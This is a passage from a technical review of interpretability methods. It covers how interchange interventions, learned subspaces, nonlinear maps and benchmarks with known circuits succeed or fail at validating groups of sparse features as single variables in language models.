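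Copying activations is particularly useful for variables that don't just increase or decrease. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). The table shows what different interventions would do on a Monday prompt.

| Intervention | Resulting point | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|
| Copy both coordinates from a Wednesday prompt | (−0.22, 0.97) | Wednesday |
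| Copy only the second coordinate | (1, 0.97) | Tuesday |
| Set both to zero | (0, 0) | All equally near |
| Multiply both by −1 | (−1, 0) | Thursday and Friday, equally near |

Only the first intervention sets the group to a specific day the researcher intended. The coordinates form one variable in the sense that both are needed to identify the day. Ablating or reversing the group could suggest that it has no clear role, even though the model uses it consistently.

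Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a curved variable in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. They found that it represents this count along curves in a small number of dimensions. Families of sparse features divide the curves into sections, with each feature responding to a particular range of counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found SAE features whose activation rises and then falls with position in the line. Automatically generated labels often missed the role of these features in counting, so a method that groups features by their labels could easily fail to group them.

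An invented family of three features shows how the choice of summary function matters. The features peak at 20, 40 and 60 characters, and each falls steadily to zero at the neighbouring peaks.

| Characters in line | Activations | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 30 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| 40 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 50 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 60 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The plain sum is always 1, so it contains no information about the count. A weighted sum with weights 20, 40 and 60 gives the right count in every row, but it also gives 40 for the setting (0.5, 0, 0.5), which no line of text produces. A later feature that responds only to the second member will respond differently to this setting than to (0, 1, 0).

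An interchange intervention avoids the problem because it always sets the family to a point on the curve. If the model then behaves as predicted, the family can count as one variable for the settings that text produces. The family may still fail a fixed-value exchange that moves it off the curve. That failure would limit the claim but would not show that the features are unrelated, since together they still represent the length of the line.

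### Can a swap create the variable it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that swapping along a learned direction can produce the predicted answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. One part of the direction differs between the base and the source but can't affect the output. The other part, which they call dormant, could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs.

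In an example with two coordinates, the output depends only on the second. The base activation is (−4, 0) and the source activation is (4, 0).

| What the researcher copies | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| Activity along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Whole vector | (4, 0) | 0 |

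The source's value along the diagonal is 8/√2 higher than the base's. Adding this difference to the base along the diagonal moves both coordinates by 4, so the second coordinate rises to a value it has on neither input. DAS would select this direction if an output of 4 matched the simple model's prediction. But copying the whole vector from the source has no effect, so the difference between the two inputs doesn't reach the output through this component.

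Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction inside an MLP layer in GPT-2's name task. The direction seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found a similar effect when models recall facts. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because many directions in their internal activity have no effect on the layer's output. They expect to find an illusory direction in most MLP layers that lie between two components, one of which passes a variable to the other.

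One could argue that the learned direction belongs to a real mechanism whose effect something else usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that their example is mathematically equivalent to two directions with opposite effects, and that a swap changes only one of them. They agree that such pairs could exist, but doubt that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain one. The disagreement is partly about what should count as a variable. A pair that cancels on every natural input can't help explain the model's ordinary behaviour, even if changing one of its directions is an effective way to control the model.

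They don't reject subspace swaps in general. In the same name task, they found a direction that does encode the position of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than swaps inside MLP layers.

Hand-made groups can have a similar problem. Suppose one feature writes in the direction (1, 1), another writes in the direction (1, −1), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Both features have an activation of 2 on the source and 0 on the base. The source activation is then (4, 0), because the two features cancel in the second coordinate. Copying both features therefore leaves the output unchanged, but copying only the first gives (2, 2) and changes it. A researcher who wants all members to push the output the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues generally do, would leave out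 the second feature and could create an effect that the full set never has. A simple check is to copy the features with opposing effects as well.

### The risk of unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, to relate the network's activations to the simple model's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

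Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs give different activations, and that for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it. The first lets the map identify the input from the activations, so it can compute that Dallas is in Texas and store "Texas" in a separate coordinate, even if the network has no such variable. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. The second assumption ensures that some activations make the network answer "Sacramento", and the map can produce them using the geography it has learned.

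Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. They repeated DAS experiments on a task about equality between pairs of objects, using nonlinear maps, and reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. On the name task, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models, and they also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. In the original equality experiments, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. More flexible maps can therefore also hide real information about where a network computes something.

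Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem. It also makes a successful swap more informative, because a linear map is less able to produce that success by itself. However, Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, and linear maps may miss these. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and a map that is too flexible can indicate a variable that the model doesn't have.

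A linear map can still handle some curved variables. The days of the week in the earlier example lie on a circle, but that circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap both of the plane's dimensions together. Only the map to the coordinates has to be linear, and the values can form a curve within those coordinates. Researchers should therefore try adding dimensions to a linear map before trying a nonlinear one.

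Researchers can also compare trained and untrained models. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed to reach perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. A flexible map can succeed even on a random network, but how complex it has to be may still reflect what training has changed. A nonlinear result would be more convincing if a map of the same complexity failed on an untrained copy of the model.

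### What a fixed group gains and loses

A hand-made group has a clear advantage over a learned subspace because nobody trained it to produce the predicted answers. If a researcher chooses the members of a "state" group using only their labels and activations, and copies their values without adjusting them, it is hard to attribute high accuracy to the map. The members also have meanings that other researchers can check, and they can come from several layers, whereas DAS usually works on one vector at a time.

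These advantages disappear if the researcher keeps changing the group until the swaps work. As with the amplified swaps, the researcher should choose the group using one set of input pairs and score it on another.

The main drawback is that failure is harder to interpret. A "state" group might score badly because the model has no state variable, because the dictionary splits the variable into features that the researcher overlooked, or because the unexplained error still holds the old state. A subspace learned with DAS at a comparable layer can help separate these possibilities. Suppose an inert group scores 50% on a balanced set of questions, a hand-made group scores 60%, and DAS scores 85% on new pairs. The hand-made group's low score would then more likely come from the choice of features than from the absence of a variable. If DAS also scored close to 50%, the simple model itself would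 be in doubt, at least for that layer and for linear maps.

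## Checking the tests on systems whose true variables are known

A grouping test can wrongly pass a group that mixes several variables or wrongly fail a group that is a single variable. Nobody can count these errors in a language model, because nobody knows the right groups. But the error rates matter. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate groups are single variables, and a test passes 90% of those and 30% of the other 80. It then passes 18 + 24 = 42 groups, and more than half of them are not single variables.

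Researchers have had to use substitutes. Arora and colleagues scored their automatic groups with the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. They calculated similarity from the attribution profiles they also used to form the groups, so a high score doesn't independently confirm the groups. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo used random controls because, they say, the field has no standard grouping method to compare with.

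Researchers can instead try the tests on systems whose variables they already know, because they wrote the rules or trained a network to follow them.

### Simulated systems with right and wrong explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a benchmark of ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a two-bit adder, a gene network, a microprocessor and a small transformer. For each system, they wrote a detailed model, a simpler model and a map between the two. The map assigns each variable in the detailed model to one group or leaves it out, and gives the rule for calculating each group's value.

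In one system, the detailed variables are the positions of 1,000 particles diffusing along a line. The simpler model is the heat equation, applied to a 50-bin histogram of the positions. A vast number of arrangements give the same histogram, and the claim is that the differences between them don't affect later histograms. Grouping features into a supernode involves the same kind of claim about them. In several other systems, including the gas, the simulator outputs the aggregate quantities, so the map only has to copy them.

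Most of the wrong explanations keep the correct groups and change something else. For example, one replaces "exclusive or" with "or" in the adder's rules, and another sets the diffusion rate to zero. Only the gene network has a wrong explanation that changes which members are in a group. In that network, a signal in cell 2 switches on a gene in the neighbouring cells 1 and 3, which form the correct group. The wrong explanation groups cells 4 and 5 instead. This still doesn't test whether the members of a group have the same effects, because the group is the last variable in the simpler model and affects nothing else.

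### Consistency error when many settings share a value

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the Causal Abstraction Error. In its top-down form, it works as follows:

1. Choose one or more variables in the simpler model at random and set them to random values.
2. For each one, draw a setting of the group's members at random from those that have the chosen value.
3. Run both models and summarise the detailed outcome with the map.
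4. Measure the distance between the two outcomes, and average it over many draws.

For a group with members x and summary function s, this gives

error = average of D(prediction at v, summarised outcome at x), with s(x) = v,

where v is the value drawn in step 1 and D is the distance. Because step 2 draws different settings with the same value, the error directly measures violations of the same-value-same-effect condition.

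The earlier three-member example shows why the error should be calculated for each setting before averaging. The settings (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) both give the group the value 2. When feature E has the weights 4, 2 and 2, it equals 4 in both settings, and a model that predicts 4 has no error. With the weights 1, 3 and 3, E is 1 in the first setting and 6 in the second. A model that predicts the midpoint, 3.5, is off by 2.5 each time, and no other single prediction has a lower average error over these two settings. Averaging E over the two settings first would give 3.5, the same as the prediction, so the error would seem to be zero.

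The bottom-up form samples the members' settings first and calculates the group's value from them. Both forms give a perfect explanation a score of zero, but they can score an imperfect one differently because they sample different settings.

Both forms also sometimes randomise the variables that the map leaves out and count any effect on the summarised outcome as an error. This check resembles causal scrubbing.

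### Which measures detected the errors

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures, including prediction error, information-theoretic scores and several causal measures. They scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and required a measure to give right explanations at most 0.10 and wrong ones at least 0.15. Only causal measures reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the benchmark scores, so the thresholds may work less well on new systems.

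They also designed six small experiments in which the wrong explanation either fits ordinary observations just as well as the right one or fails only under particular interventions. The table compares interchange intervention accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues define it, with two versions of the consistency error.

| What is wrong with the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | Consistency error without the outside check | Consistency error with it |
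|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects prey numbers | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| It omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| It has the wrong intermediate value, but a later rule compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| It adds a causal link that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| It has the wrong threshold for a value that never occurs naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
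| It leaves out a real causal link | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The backup path is the most relevant case for language models. The output is "m or (a exclusive-or b)", but the explanation includes only m. The path has no effect when a and b are equal, and it turns the output on when a researcher changes just one of them. Testing m alone won't reveal the error, however thorough the tests are. The backup heads in GPT-2's name task are similarly hard to find by testing only the primary heads.

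In the third experiment, the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Copying m from an input where x is 3 gives z = 9 in both models, so a swap can't distinguish them. Setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the true system and z = 7 in the explanation. The error is in the scale of m, not in which components belong to it, so a swap may be good enough for testing a claim about grouping even though it doesn't detect the error.

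The last two results for interchange intervention accuracy are the opposite of what its definition predicts. Copying the intermediate variable from another input should reveal a missing link, and natural inputs shouldn't supply the value needed to reveal the wrong threshold. The results may reflect how Méloux and colleagues implemented the measure.

The evidence for the outside check's advantage comes mainly from the first two experiments, since at most two of the ten larger systems have any variables outside the map. A wrong explanation counted as "detected" if its scores differed significantly from the right one's over 100 runs. A researcher studying a language model has no correct explanation to compare with the proposed one, and has to decide whether a single score is low enough.

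About 30 interventions were enough to detect the error in most systems, but rare errors needed more. In a transformer that ranks a list of numbers, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. That is true of one in ℓ random lists of length ℓ, and detecting the error with 95% probability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. By the same rule, a feature group that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would need about 2,500 well-chosen interventions, far more than most case studies use.

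### Why a correct grouping can fail

A correct grouping can still have a high consistency error if the equations relating the variables are wrong. In the gas simulation at low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023, and the more detailed Van der Waals equation had an error of 0.014. At high density, both errors rose to about 1. The variables were the same, but the equations no longer described how they were related. A researcher could similarly reject a good "state" group because the rest of the proposed mechanism was wrong.

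Méloux and colleagues also include two baseline measures that, like a fixed-value exchange, compare settings with the same group value. One varies a single group, and the other redraws the members of all the input groups while keeping every group's value fixed. Neither needs a predicted outcome, so they can't detect a wrong equation, and a wrong equation can't make a good group fail.

The disturbance can also make a correct explanation fail the test. In the experiment with the wrong threshold, randomising the outside variables sometimes pushed the system into states it never reaches naturally. This raised the error of the correct explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one. In the gene network, the correct explanation again scored worse because bottom-up sampling drew settings close to the cut-offs between values, where a little noise could change a variable's value.

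Tests can also give false passes when researchers can choose the map freely, as Sutter and colleagues showed on networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself stop a researcher from making the map complex enough to pass.

### Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

The Tracr compiler converts a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. But compiled networks are unrealistic, because most of their weights and activations are zero and their features don't share directions. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 transformers that are more realistic and were trained to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified circuit for the name task.

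Interchange intervention training makes matching swaps in a network and a simple causal model, and penalises the network whenever their outputs differ. Networks trained this way can reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy and still compute part of the answer outside the intended circuit.

Suppose the simple model computes 3x + 2, and the network outputs A + B − C, where A is 3x + 2 and B and C both equal x. With x = 1, the output is 5. Copying A from an input where x is 4 changes the output to 14, as the simple model predicts. But copying only B from that input gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although under the explanation, B should have no effect.

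Gupta and colleagues therefore developed a stricter version, which also swaps components outside the circuit during training and penalises any change this causes in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. In networks trained without the stricter penalty, swapping outside components often changed the output.

Even in the strictly trained networks, replacing components outside the planted circuit with their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A component that always outputs 5 would produce this pattern, because its average is also 5, while setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on. The problem may be smaller for sparse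 features, since they are normally zero on most inputs.

Known circuits can also settle comparisons between methods. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had identified by hand showed little difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, two programs for finding circuits. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

These results concern finding circuits, not choosing between groupings of features. In the models based on compiled programs, each attention head in the simple model corresponds to one head in the trained network. The name-task model assigns each variable to a whole layer, which training swaps as one unit. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a test would accept a group that merges two variables, or reject one that reunites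 the pieces of a split variable.

### A dictionary direction that merges two features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an example of a merged variable in a toy network with known features. The network had to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. It dropped the ten least important and represented the other 22. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 features each on the compressed activations, and matched each true feature to the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery.

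To test a match causally, Bal activated one true feature alone and ablated its matched dictionary feature. If the dictionary feature never fired, ablating it could not change anything. The table gives the results for a good dictionary, which keeps four features active at a time, and a poor one, which keeps 13.

| Dictionary | True features recovered | Recovered, but the match never fired |
|---|---|---|
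| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 |

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for the poor dictionary, up to 77%. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches never fired, but it includes matches below the 0.90 threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above that threshold.

Both failures in the good dictionary have the same cause. The toy network stores true features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and dictionary feature 78 lies along the same line. It always fires for feature 1, and ablating it changes feature 1's output 535 times as much as it changes the others on average. Its similarity to feature 8 is 0.9997 when the sign is ignored, but it never fires for feature 8 because dictionary activations can't be negative. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average effect on the others.

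Steering by negative factors can therefore mislead. Multiplying dictionary feature 78 by −2 would suppress feature 1 but also add feature 8. If feature 8 changed the answer, a researcher could wrongly attribute the change to feature 1. Supernode experiments that steer negatively face the same risk wherever a model stores two concepts in opposite directions. Comparing the result with plain ablation would help reveal the error.

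The example is weaker evidence that the dictionary failed to recover feature 8, because the matching ignores sign and could have overlooked another dictionary feature that points in the right direction and does fire. The experiments also used one training run per dictionary and tested features one at a time, so they don't show how errors in individual matches would affect a group.

Bal also tried the method on a public dictionary for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. Only seven passed a lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven matched a feature that never fired. One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That feature may merge several concepts. Errors in the concept directions could also explain the result, because Bal had to estimate each direction from eight positive and eight negative prompts.

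### From planted variables to hand-made groups

How these tests fail should carry over to language models better than how often they fail. If a swap can score 100% in a tiny network while outside components affect the answer, the same could happen in a larger network. But Bal's figure of 2 in 22 can't be used to estimate how many members of a "Texas" group are mislabelled, and 30 interventions may be far too few for a group that spans several layers.

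Planted variables are also unusually easy to isolate. Each InterpBench network performs one task, while a language model performs many with the same components. Strict training penalises any effect that outside components have on the answer, so it discourages the backups that make a real group look unimportant when a researcher ablates that group. The benchmark probably understates how often redundancy causes real groups to fail the tests.

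Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. That is reasonable for many methods, but their results suggest that methods based on simple gradients are an exception. These methods did poorly, but the strictly trained networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right result. Ordinary language models may not have this problem, and Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of most single-feature effects in them.

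A more realistic check of the tests used on supernodes would use networks trained to have the same difficulties as real feature groups. A researcher could train one network in which two components carry interchangeable parts of the same variable, and another in which two components carry separate variables that usually agree. A third network could include a backup that responds only when the main components are missing. Running the same suppression, swap and fixed-value exchange tests on all three would show how often each test accepts the wrong group or rejects the right one.
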